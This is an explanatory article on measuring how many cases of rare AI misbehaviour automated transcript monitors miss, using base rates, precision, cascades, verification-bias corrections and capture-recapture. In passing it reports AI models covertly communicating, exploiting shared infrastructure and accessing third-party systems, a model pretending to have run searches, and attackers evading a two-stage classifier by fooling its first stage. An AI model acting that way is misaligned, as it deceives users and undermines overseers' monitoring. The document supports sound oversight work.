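# Estimating the recall of automated classifiers for rare safety-relevant behaviours in large transcript sets

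## Recall, precision and base rate in a set of transcripts

Companies that build AI systems, and outside bodies that test them, search transcripts of what those systems do for misconduct such as lying to a user, taking an unauthorised action or cheating on a test. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so automated classifiers do most of the searching and flag those they classify as showing the behaviour. Recall is the share of the true cases that a classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags about ten thousand transcripts out of a million. People can read those ten thousand and discard the false alarms, but to calculate recall they also need to know how many true cases the classifier missed among the other 990,000.

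Developers face this question in their own monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its most advanced models across most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which separate AI models review transcripts of agents' actions and flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers examine what was flagged and decide how to respond. Any rate of misbehaviour measured this way depends on which failures the system can detect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges this limit in its own measurements and notes that the monitors may miss some failures.

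Evaluators have the same problem with test runs. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners to find flawed test tasks, such as those where the answer was visible in the files given to the model. They automated the search because a run can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) per task, too many to read by hand. Even if each transcript took only five minutes to read, a million would take one person more than 83,000 hours, or about forty working years. The practical guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) therefore advises people to read a sample.

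### Transcripts, scores and thresholds

A transcript is the record of one AI conversation or agent run. It contains the messages, the tool calls (commands the model uses to search the web, edit files or run code) and, if the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A transcript that shows the behaviour in question is a positive, whether or not the classifier flagged it. Usually a human reader judges whether a transcript shows the behaviour, and these judgements are unreliable when the behaviour is loosely defined.

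A classifier is any automated procedure that marks a transcript as showing the behaviour or not, such as a keyword search, a small trained model, or a large language model prompted with a description of the behaviour. Most classifiers first produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Mohl and colleagues had their scanners grade each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether the model passes the task), and counted a grade of 2 or more as a flag. A threshold of 1 would also have flagged transcripts with only potential evidence of a flaw. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same, usually with more false alarms. Because recall depends on the threshold in this way, a recall figure is incomplete unless the threshold is reported with it.

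Many monitoring systems chain several classifiers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, starting with activation probes (lightweight classifiers that work on a model's internal activity) and continuing to a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company set the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means some false alarms. In a chain like this, "flagged" has to refer to a particular stage. If one stage passes on 90% of the positives and the next picks out 90% of those, their combined recall is 81%.

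### The table of flags against truth

Setting the classifier's flags against the truth gives four cells, and every transcript falls into exactly one of them.

| | Positive | Not a positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true find (TP) | false alarm (FP) |
| **Unflagged** | missed case (FN) | rightly unflagged (TN) |

The abbreviations are the customary ones, for true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. With N for the number of all transcripts, five rates follow:

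- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positives that the classifier flags. Other names for it are sensitivity and true-positive rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged transcripts that are positives.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of transcripts without the behaviour that the classifier flags all the same. Some papers give specificity instead, which is one minus this rate.
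- Base rate = (TP + FN) / N, the share of all transcripts that are positives, also known as prevalence.
- Elusion rate = FN / (FN + TN), the share of the unflagged set that consists of missed cases.

Precision depends only on the top row of the table, so anyone who reads the flagged transcripts can calculate it. The elusion rate depends only on the bottom row. Recall is much harder to estimate than precision because it depends on one cell from each row.

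A transcript may be unflagged because the classifier never examined it. In *Emergence World* (2026), a study of AI agents living together in simulated worlds, a language model judged the agents' actions in batches of 50. When a request to the judging model failed, the software silently recorded the whole batch as free of violations, which left up to 200 actions unjudged in each of two runs. Any violations among those actions count as missed cases, just like violations that the judge examined but did not flag.

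### A running example

In an invented set of 1,000,000 transcripts, 500 contain the behaviour, a base rate of 0.05%. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 400 of those 500 and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,500 transcripts without the behaviour, which is 9,995.

| | Positive | Not a positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 | 9,995 | 10,395 |
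| **Unflagged** | 100 | 989,505 | 989,605 |
| **Total** | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 400 / 10,395, or 3.8%. The classifier raises about 25 false alarms for every true positive because transcripts without the behaviour are so much more numerous. The elusion rate is 100 / 989,605, or about 1 in 10,000. When the behaviour is rare, the elusion rate can be low even if recall is poor. A classifier that flagged nothing would leave all 500 positives in the unflagged set, so its recall would be zero, but its elusion rate would still be only 1 in 2,000.

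The example's base rate of 0.05%, or 50 per 100,000, is plausible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5-series models, using a language model to grade them for 20 categories of misbehaviour. The rates ranged from about 0.1 per 100,000 assistant turns, for extremist content from GPT-5, to about 268, for fabricated facts from GPT-5.2. However, these rates count what the grader flagged, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues warn that their graders may be imperfect. A flagged share can differ greatly from the base rate. The classifier in the example flags 1.04% of all transcripts, about 21 times the true share.

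Real error rates vary even more widely. For single scanners, Mohl and colleagues estimated recall between 17% and 93% and false-positive rates between 3% and 16%, depending on the scanner model and the type of flaw. The graders that Williams and colleagues used must have had far lower false-positive rates. They flagged 63 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns for harassment, so they cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.06% of the turns without harassment. The example's 1% false-positive rate lies between those of the two studies.

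In a real search, unlike in this invented example, reviewers who read all 10,395 flagged transcripts could fill in only the top row of the table, with 400 true positives and 9,995 false positives. For the bottom row, they would know only the total of 989,605 unflagged transcripts. Recall would be 80% if 100 of those were missed cases and 12% if 3,000 were, and the top row would be the same either way.

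Gathering enough known positives to test the classifier is also difficult. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 verified positives for a usable estimate of recall, and estimated that finding them at a base rate of 10% would require screening about 1,000 transcripts by hand. At the example's base rate of 0.05%, it would require screening about 200,000.

Some studies assume a value for recall instead of measuring it. Williams and colleagues measured known categories of misbehaviour and also searched for new ones. When they tested whether any new kinds had appeared, they assumed perfect recall for every new kind that occurred at least ten times in a sample of roughly 700,000. Their evidence for the audit's sensitivity came from a single, fairly common behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit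 would have caught this behaviour before release, but they call this limited evidence.

### Why accuracy is no help

Accuracy is the share of all transcripts that the classifier marks correctly, (TP + TN) / N. It is nearly useless here because it depends almost entirely on the transcripts without the behaviour. In the example, a classifier that flags nothing is right about all 999,500 of those transcripts and wrong about only the 500 positives, so its accuracy is 99.95%. The classifier that finds 400 of the 500 positives correctly leaves 989,505 transcripts unflagged, so its accuracy is lower, at 98.99%.

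Mohl and colleagues preferred the F1 score for this reason. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which excludes the transcripts that were correctly left unflagged. A classifier that flags nothing gets an F1 of zero, as it should. But F1 cannot stand in for recall either, because two classifiers that miss very different numbers of transcripts can have the same score. The example's classifier has an F1 of 0.073, and so does one that flags only 45 transcripts and is right about 20 of them, with a precision of 44% and a recall of 4%.

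### What counts as one case

The rates above are all shares of transcripts, but they could also be shares of messages or incidents, and published work uses various units. Williams and colleagues had their graders label only the final assistant turn of each conversation. *Emergence World* counted single actions. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs one episode of AI agents coordinating on a third-party wiki, drew its test sample from 309,235 sentences from that episode. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) checked detectors of agent behaviour on a sample of 40 whole traces and, separately, on 60 single events. The definition of an event also affected its results. Estimated recall against one annotator's labels was 83% after eight repeats of an identical tool call, which the definition excluded, were no longer counted as misses.

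The base rate and the false-positive rate can change greatly when the unit changes from transcripts to messages. Suppose each transcript in the running example holds 100 messages and each positive transcript contains one offending message. The base rate per message is then 500 in 100 million, a hundredth of the base rate per transcript. If a classifier checks each message separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, with independent errors, it will wrongly flag at least one message in 63% of harmless transcripts. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% per transcript, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.01% of harmless messages.

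Small units also provide less context, so a lie by omission that is plain from the whole transcript may not be visible in any one message. The judge in *Emergence World* received each action only within its batch of 50, with the descriptive field cut off at 300 characters, and so missed subtler deception such as omission and misleading framing.

One incident can span several transcripts, so counting incidents can give different figures from counting transcripts. In its account of a security incident during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI describes several models that communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and accessed third-party systems. This single incident is spread over the records of every model that took part.

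Suppose that 300 of the 500 positives in the running example belong to one such incident and the other 200 are isolated cases, which makes 201 incidents. An incident counts as found if the classifier flags at least one of its transcripts. The classifier flags 400 of the positives, so its recall per transcript is 80% whichever ones they are. If they are all 300 from the large incident and 100 of the isolated cases, the classifier has found 101 of the 201 incidents, or 50%. If they are 200 from the large incident and all 200 isolated cases, it has found every incident.

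The right unit depends on what the estimate is for. A response team that opens an investigation after a single flag mostly cares about incidents. A developer who wants to compare how often two models misbehave needs a unit that both models produce in the same way, such as the assistant turn. Whoever runs the search has to choose the unit before counting starts and use it for the positives, the flags and the total. The running example uses transcripts as the unit.

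## Why most flags are false when the behaviour is rare

In the running example the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless transcripts, yet 96% of its flags are false alarms. Bayes' rule explains how both can be true. It converts the probability of a flag given the behaviour into the probability of the behaviour given a flag. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. A transcript drawn at random is a flagged positive with probability b × r, and a false alarm with probability (1 − b) × f. Every flag is one or the other, so

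precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

For the running example this gives 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.009995), or 3.8%. The same classifier, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, would produce very different results on a million transcripts at other base rates:

| Base rate | Positives | True finds | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per true find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
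| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% | 1.2 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 400 | 9,995 | 3.8% | 25 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 1,250 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because almost all the transcripts are harmless at all three base rates. The number of correct flags falls in proportion to the base rate.

The odds that a flagged transcript is a positive are the odds before the flag, b / (1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, r / f, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 1,999 and the likelihood ratio is 80, so a flag raises them to about 1 to 25. Better recall would help little, since a classifier that found all 500 positives with the same false-positive rate would have a likelihood ratio of 100 and a precision of only 4.8%. Lowering the false-positive rate can help much more. For half the flags to be right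 at a recall of 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0004 / 0.9995, or about 1 in 2,500. For nine in ten to be right, it would have to fall to about 1 in 22,500.

False alarms take up reviewers' time. If each flag takes ten minutes to read, the example's 10,395 flags take about 1,730 hours, or 4.3 hours for each true find. At a base rate of 0.001%, the total would be nearly the same, but it would come to more than 200 hours for each of the eight true finds.

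### The argument in computer security

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before there were AI transcripts to search. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. It introduces the problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and put that chance near 99%.

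Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the same false-positive rate gives a precision of 58%. He also grouped the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 events then produces about 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. In published tests, Axelsson found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting his requirements.

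Detectors have since improved less than one might expect. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put the false-positive rates of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. Other researchers have studied how to respond to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless.

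Evaluation practice has also been slow to change. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used at least some performance measures that did not suit the application. They also surveyed the researchers who wrote those papers, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security research.

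Evaluations of detectors for AI agents follow the same practices. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or anomalous behaviour in agents' records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

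### What the ROC area and balanced test sets hide

Many evaluations summarise a classifier by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

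Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the base rate, so the area under it stays the same as the behaviour becomes rarer, while precision falls. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives the example of a violence-prediction tool with an area of 0.70. Its precision is about 70% when half the people assessed go on to be violent, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on agent records. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

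AUROC also gives equal weight to all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, although a search for rare behaviour can only use the very lowest. Suppose classifier A gives its highest scores to 0.1% of the harmless transcripts and ranks every positive just below them, for an AUROC of 0.999. Classifier B ranks 80% of the positives above everything else but scores the remaining 20% no better than chance, for an AUROC of 0.90. If the threshold in the running example allows at most 500 false alarms, A would find no positives, while B would find 400 without any false alarms.

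Real detectors can also rank differently by AUROC and by precision. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compares a purpose-built detector with two language-model monitors on 4,200 decisions, of which 503 were violations. The monitors had the higher AUROC, 0.96 against 0.90, but their precision was 72% and 74%, against 98% for the detector. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.957. Its recall was 64% at a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate within 5%, and 74% at one meant to keep it within 10%. Even the 5% limit would allow about 50,000 false alarms in the running example.

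Balanced test sets, in which half the transcripts are positives, also make a classifier look better than it is. On such a set, the example's classifier has a precision of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01), or 98.8%, and an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 3.8% and 0.07 at the example's base rate. A tester can correct for this by taking recall and the false-positive rate from the balanced set and putting them into the precision formula with a realistic base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, reports precision this way, at a stated base rate.

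The correction assumes that the harmless transcripts in the test resemble those in the real search. This often isn't true, and the false-positive rate depends heavily on how many harmless transcripts look suspicious. Abbasi and colleagues moved the precision of their detector between 3.9% and 11.7% by changing only the mix of harmless sessions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts but 14% of short prompts about legitimate security work.

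A more useful report gives recall at a stated, very low false-positive rate, measured on harmless transcripts like those in the search. The base rate and the available reading time determine how low that rate should be. For the running example, the report should include recall at a false-positive rate of 0.04%, where half the flags would be right. Measuring a rate this low takes many harmless transcripts. A sample of 1,000 would most likely produce no false alarms, and 25,000 would produce about ten. Random samples of ordinary traffic can supply them, because almost every transcript is harmless when the behaviour is very rare.

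Recall at a single low false-positive rate can be noisy because it depends on how a handful of harmless transcripts score. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of low-compute monitors, therefore uses a "log-space AUROC". This is the area under the ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, taken only between 0.1% and 10%, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measure and range. This measure is better than the ordinary area for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't cover the 0.04% false-positive rate required in the running example. At 0.1%, the lowest rate it covers, a classifier with 80% recall would have a precision of only 29%.

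### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this also lowers recall, slightly or severely depending on how well the scores separate positives from harmless transcripts. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that a guard model (a language model that checks another model's output) had an average recall of 44.1% at a false-positive rate of 2%, 38.8% at 1% and 33.7% at 0.5%. At these rates, moving from 2% to 0.5% in the running example would remove about 15,000 false alarms and miss 52 more true cases. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, reviewers would save about 48 hours of reading for each additional case missed.

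Other classifiers lose much more recall at a stricter threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason in writing before judging whether a text was safe. At its default threshold, the model had an average recall of 76.9% across nine test sets and a false-positive rate of 15.3%. When they tightened the threshold on each set to hold the false-positive rate to 1%, average recall fell to 13.8%.

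The written reasoning was part of the cause. Without it, the classifier was less accurate overall but kept a recall of 40.0% at the same 1% false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed scores towards 0 and 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the model's probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Raising the threshold can't remove such false alarms without also losing true cases, because they score just as high. A developer who chooses the more accurate version of a classifier may therefore get worse recall at the threshold they use.

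Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case, and the base rate affects that trade-off too. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. In the running example, even with that tenfold weight, one missed case adds as much to the weighted sum as about 200 false alarms. This is because the weights apply to rates, and one missed case adds 1/500 to the miss rate while one false alarm adds 1/999,500 to the false-positive rate.

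A threshold chosen on test data may also perform differently in use. Abbasi and colleagues found that thresholds they had set on training data were no longer valid when agents used tools absent from that data. The false-positive rate therefore needs rechecking on the transcripts being searched.

### A second classifier on the flags

A second, more expensive classifier can check what the first one flags. Suppose that in the running example it keeps 90% of the true finds and 2% of the false alarms. This leaves 360 of the 400 true finds and about 200 of the 9,995 false alarms. Precision rises from 3.8% to 64%, and the reading time falls from 1,730 hours to 93. Total recall falls from 80% to 72%, the product of the two stages' recalls (80% × 90%).

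The 90% in this calculation is a conditional recall, the share of the first classifier's true positives that the second classifier also flags. It may differ from the second classifier's recall on all positives, so a developer has to measure it on transcripts that passed the first stage. The 2% is a conditional false-positive rate and has to be measured in the same way. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, shows that separately measured rates can be multiplied only if the two classifiers' errors are independent given the true label. If the second classifier makes the same mistakes as the first, it removes few false alarms. With a conditional false-positive rate of 50% instead of 2%, about 5,000 false alarms would remain in the example and precision would be 6.7%. *Agentic Security* therefore treats two prompts to the same underlying model as one detector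 with a longer running time.

A second stage that sees only flagged transcripts cannot recover the 100 positives that the first one missed. The first threshold should therefore be loose, as it is for the probes in OpenAI's layered monitoring. Suppose a looser first threshold gives a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the second classifier performs as before. Total recall is then 85.5%, which is higher than the first classifier achieved alone at its old threshold, and precision is 30%. The second classifier must process about 50,000 transcripts instead of 10,400, and human reviewers must read about 1,430.

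Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how little computation the first stage could use. They trained classifiers to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and about 2,500 prompts that human testers had used successfully against an earlier system. The harmless test prompts included many borderline cases, so false-positive rates were probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

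The low-compute classifiers reused the guarded model's internal computations. One was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, which was computed at every token and smoothed with a moving average. Its performance fell between that of two separate classifiers that would take about 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the guarded model. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer gave nearly the same performance as a separate classifier that would take 25% as much compute.

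In the two-stage tests, a classifier that needed little compute passed every prompt scoring above a threshold to a classifier built from the largest model. Total compute was the first stage's compute plus the second's multiplied by the share of harmless prompts passed on. Using the probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in log-space AUROC. At some settings, the pair did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since a first stage with a low threshold removes many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged and few harmful ones. However, log-space AUROC averages over many thresholds and does not give the recall at any one of them. The researchers also did not test the pair against attackers trying to evade it, who could avoid the large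 classifier entirely if they could reliably fool the weaker first stage.

Anthropic later ran a two-stage system on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one month a probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to a second classifier, and that the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%. The flag rate does not limit recall in this way. The paper's evidence on misses comes from about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, which produced one serious vulnerability. These attempts show how hard the system is to defeat on purpose, but they don't measure the share of true cases it flags.

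In some cascades, the first stage can flag a transcript without sending it to the second. Total recall is then the share of positives that the first stage flags directly plus the share that it refers and the second stage catches. If the first stage flags 60% of the positives directly and refers another 30%, of which the second stage catches 90%, total recall is 60% + 27% = 87%. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify inputs with very high or very low scores and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. Their best combination sent about 8% of inputs to the language model and had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

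### When flags are cheap to check

Low precision arguably does little harm if people can check flags quickly. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, reports far more false positives than expected and attributes them to the base rate, but still recommends that analysts sift through them rather than risk missing real attacks. For a single search this is often right. If each flag took 30 seconds to check, the running example's 10,395 flags would take 87 hours, or 13 minutes for each true find, and few organisations would accept lower recall to save that time.

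The case for accepting many false flags is weaker when flags arrive every day or each one interrupts someone's work. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of AI judges that check the actions of security-testing agents before they run, treats a miss as the worse error but warns that false alarms add up to "approval fatigue". It recommends one setting that keeps recall high at low cost and another that raises recall as far as possible before precision falls sharply. The base rate also matters, because at 0.001% even 30-second checks would take more than ten hours for each true find.

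Reviewers may also stop looking carefully. Axelsson argued that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. His evidence came from studies of industrial plants and ships, and he acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection, so the 50% figure may not apply to people reading transcripts. Careless review lowers overall recall, because the recall of human review multiplies with that of the classifiers. Suppose that reviewers of the 10,395 flags mistakenly dismiss one in five true positives, while reviewers who receive only the 560 flags left by the second classifier dismiss one in twenty. The first group confirms 320 of the 500 positives, and the second group confirms 342, even though the second classifier had already discarded 40 true positives.

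## What flags alone can and cannot show about recall

Reading every flagged transcript is not enough to calculate recall. The argument runs as follows:

1. Calculating recall requires the number of missed cases.
2. Every missed case lies in the unflagged set.
3. Labels on flagged transcripts are compatible with any number of positives in the unflagged set.
4. Therefore labels on flagged transcripts can't determine recall, however many there are and however accurate.

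Only the claim about labels needs proof, and two versions of the running example prove it. In both, the classifier flags the same 10,395 transcripts, and reviewers find the same 400 positives among them.

| | High-recall world | Low-recall world |
|---|---|---|
| True finds | 400 | 400 |
| False alarms | 9,995 | 9,995 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 1,600 |
| All positives | 500 | 2,000 |
| Base rate | 0.05% | 0.2% |
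| Recall | 80% | 20% |

Reviewers who see only the flags have the same evidence in both worlds. In statistical terms, recall is not identifiable from such data, meaning that different values of recall can produce the same observations. A bigger search would not help, because two million transcripts of the same kind would yield about 800 true finds in either world.

The flags are enough to estimate or bound some other quantities. Precision is 3.8% in both worlds, and the false-positive rate hardly differs (1.000% against 1.002%). The base rate must be at least 0.04%, since reviewers have already found 400 positives. Recall, however, could be anywhere from 0.04%, if every unflagged transcript is a positive, to 100%, if the classifier missed nothing. A developer with good reason to think the set holds at most 1,000 positives could conclude that recall is at least 40%, but that reason would have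 to come from somewhere other than the flags.

The scores of the true finds can indicate how many positives lie below the threshold, but only for the kinds of positive that the classifier recognises. Suppose that most of the 400 true finds score far above the threshold and only a handful score just above it. This suggests that few positives of those kinds lie below it. But a form of cheating that the classifier's prompt doesn't describe may score close to zero. The 1,500 extra missed cases in the low-recall world could all be of this sort, and the scores of the true finds would be the same.

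### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers call the mistake of ignoring this gap verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive test, such as a biopsy, so doctors learn little about illness among those who test negative. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews of the problem. One found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and the other found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

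In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in which doctors screen 500 patients for cancer with an imaging test. Of the 100 patients with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the test caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

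Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales the biopsy results up to all the patients with the same test result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal images had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal images had it, which implies 50 among all 400. Corrected recall is therefore 67 / 117, or 57%. In the terms used for transcripts,

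recall = (p₁ × n₁) / (p₁ × n₁ + p₀ × n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the flagged and unflagged sets, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of positives among the transcripts that reviewers checked in each.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, whether a patient gets a biopsy does not depend on whether they are ill. Statisticians call this "missing at random". If doctors pick out the patients with normal images who have worrying symptoms, p₀ will be too high. The error can be very large for transcripts. Suppose that in the high-recall world, where the true recall is 80%, reviewers read 40 unflagged transcripts because users had complained about them, and 5 are positives. If we count only the transcripts that reviewers read, recall is 400 / 405, or 98.8%. If we apply the correction as though these 40 were typical, we estimate that 12.5% of the 989,605 unflagged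 transcripts, or about 124,000, are missed cases, which gives a recall of 0.3%.

If nobody checks any test-negatives, the formula has no value for p₀. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, point out that the assumption then fails by design, and they recommend giving the definitive test to a random share of the patients who test negative. Their own data, from a prostate cancer study with three screening tests, came close to this failure. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, because a separate computer system had detected a lesion. The formula would have applied his result to the other 220, implying that they all had cancer if his biopsy was positive and that none did if it was negative.

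Even with random checks, the correction is fragile when the checks find few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, corrected recall is 57% with five cancers among the 40 biopsies of patients with normal images, 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected recall of 100%. They calculate that a single missed case would have reduced this to 70%. Missed cases are much rarer in the running example. More than 99% of the time, 40 random checks of the unflagged set would find none, giving a corrected recall of 100%.

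Verification bias need not affect precision. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the share of people testing positive who have the condition can be estimated without bias as long as the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result. Reviewers who can't read all 10,395 flags can therefore estimate precision from a random sample of them. If they instead start with the flags that look most alarming for reasons other than the classifier's score, their estimate will be too high.

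### Comparing two classifiers

Flags can still show which of two classifiers has the higher recall, and by what factor. Suppose a second classifier, B, searches the same million transcripts as the original one, now called A, and reviewers label every transcript that either of them flags. A finds 400 positives and B finds 300. Each classifier's recall is its number of finds divided by the same unknown number of positives, P, so

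recall of A / recall of B = (400 / P) / (300 / P) = 400 / 300 = 1.33.

A's recall is a third higher than B's, whatever the total number of positives, P. With 500 positives, A's recall is 80% and B's is 60%, and with 2,000 they are 20% and 15%.

Cancer researchers use this ratio when they can't justify biopsies for people who test negative. Coibion et al. (1994), in *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions*, could not calculate recall for the cervical screening tests they studied because women with negative results had no biopsy, so they divided one test's detection rate by another's. The ratio is often enough for a developer to choose between two prompts for a classifier or to check that an update has not made it worse. If reviewers only need to know which of two classifiers has the higher recall, and not the ratio, they can skip the transcripts that both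 flag, since those add equally to both counts.

Both classifiers must search sets with the same base rate. If A runs on January's transcripts and B on February's, a rise in misbehaviour makes B look better. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) deals with a medical version of this problem. In a trial of tests for human papillomavirus, women assigned to have a sample taken by a health worker withdrew more often than women who could take their own, and the women who withdrew may have had a higher risk of disease. If so, comparing the numbers of detected cases could mislead.

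Their solution is to give each test to the people who were positive on the other. The ratio of A's recall to B's equals the share of B's confirmed finds that A also flags, divided by the share of A's confirmed finds that B also flags. If B has 300 confirmed finds, A has 400, and 240 are common to both, the ratio is (240 / 300) / (240 / 400), or 0.80 / 0.60, which is 1.33 again. The two shares can come from different months, because neither depends on the number of positives. But the kinds of positive must stay similar, so that the chance of both classifiers flagging one is the same in both months.

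A second classifier also gives an upper bound on recall. If A and B both find 240 of the same positives, together they find 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different ones. The set contains at least that many, so A's recall is at most 400 / 460, or 87%. Adding more classifiers can't give a lower bound in this way, because there may always be positives that all of them miss.

### Estimating the missed cases from overlap

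Capture-recapture is a method that tries to estimate those positives too. It comes from the counting of animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later makes a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, then the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. With two classifiers, A's finds are the marked fish and B's finds are the second catch. If A flags the same share of B's finds as it does of all positives, then

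common finds / finds of B = finds of A / all positives.

Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen formula:

all positives = (finds of A × finds of B) / common finds.

If A finds 400, B finds 300 and both find 240 of the same transcripts, the estimated total is 400 × 300 / 240 = 500, which is the true number in the high-recall world. A's estimated recall is 400 / 500, or 80%, which equals the share of B's finds that A also flags. The calculation requires reading only the flagged transcripts.

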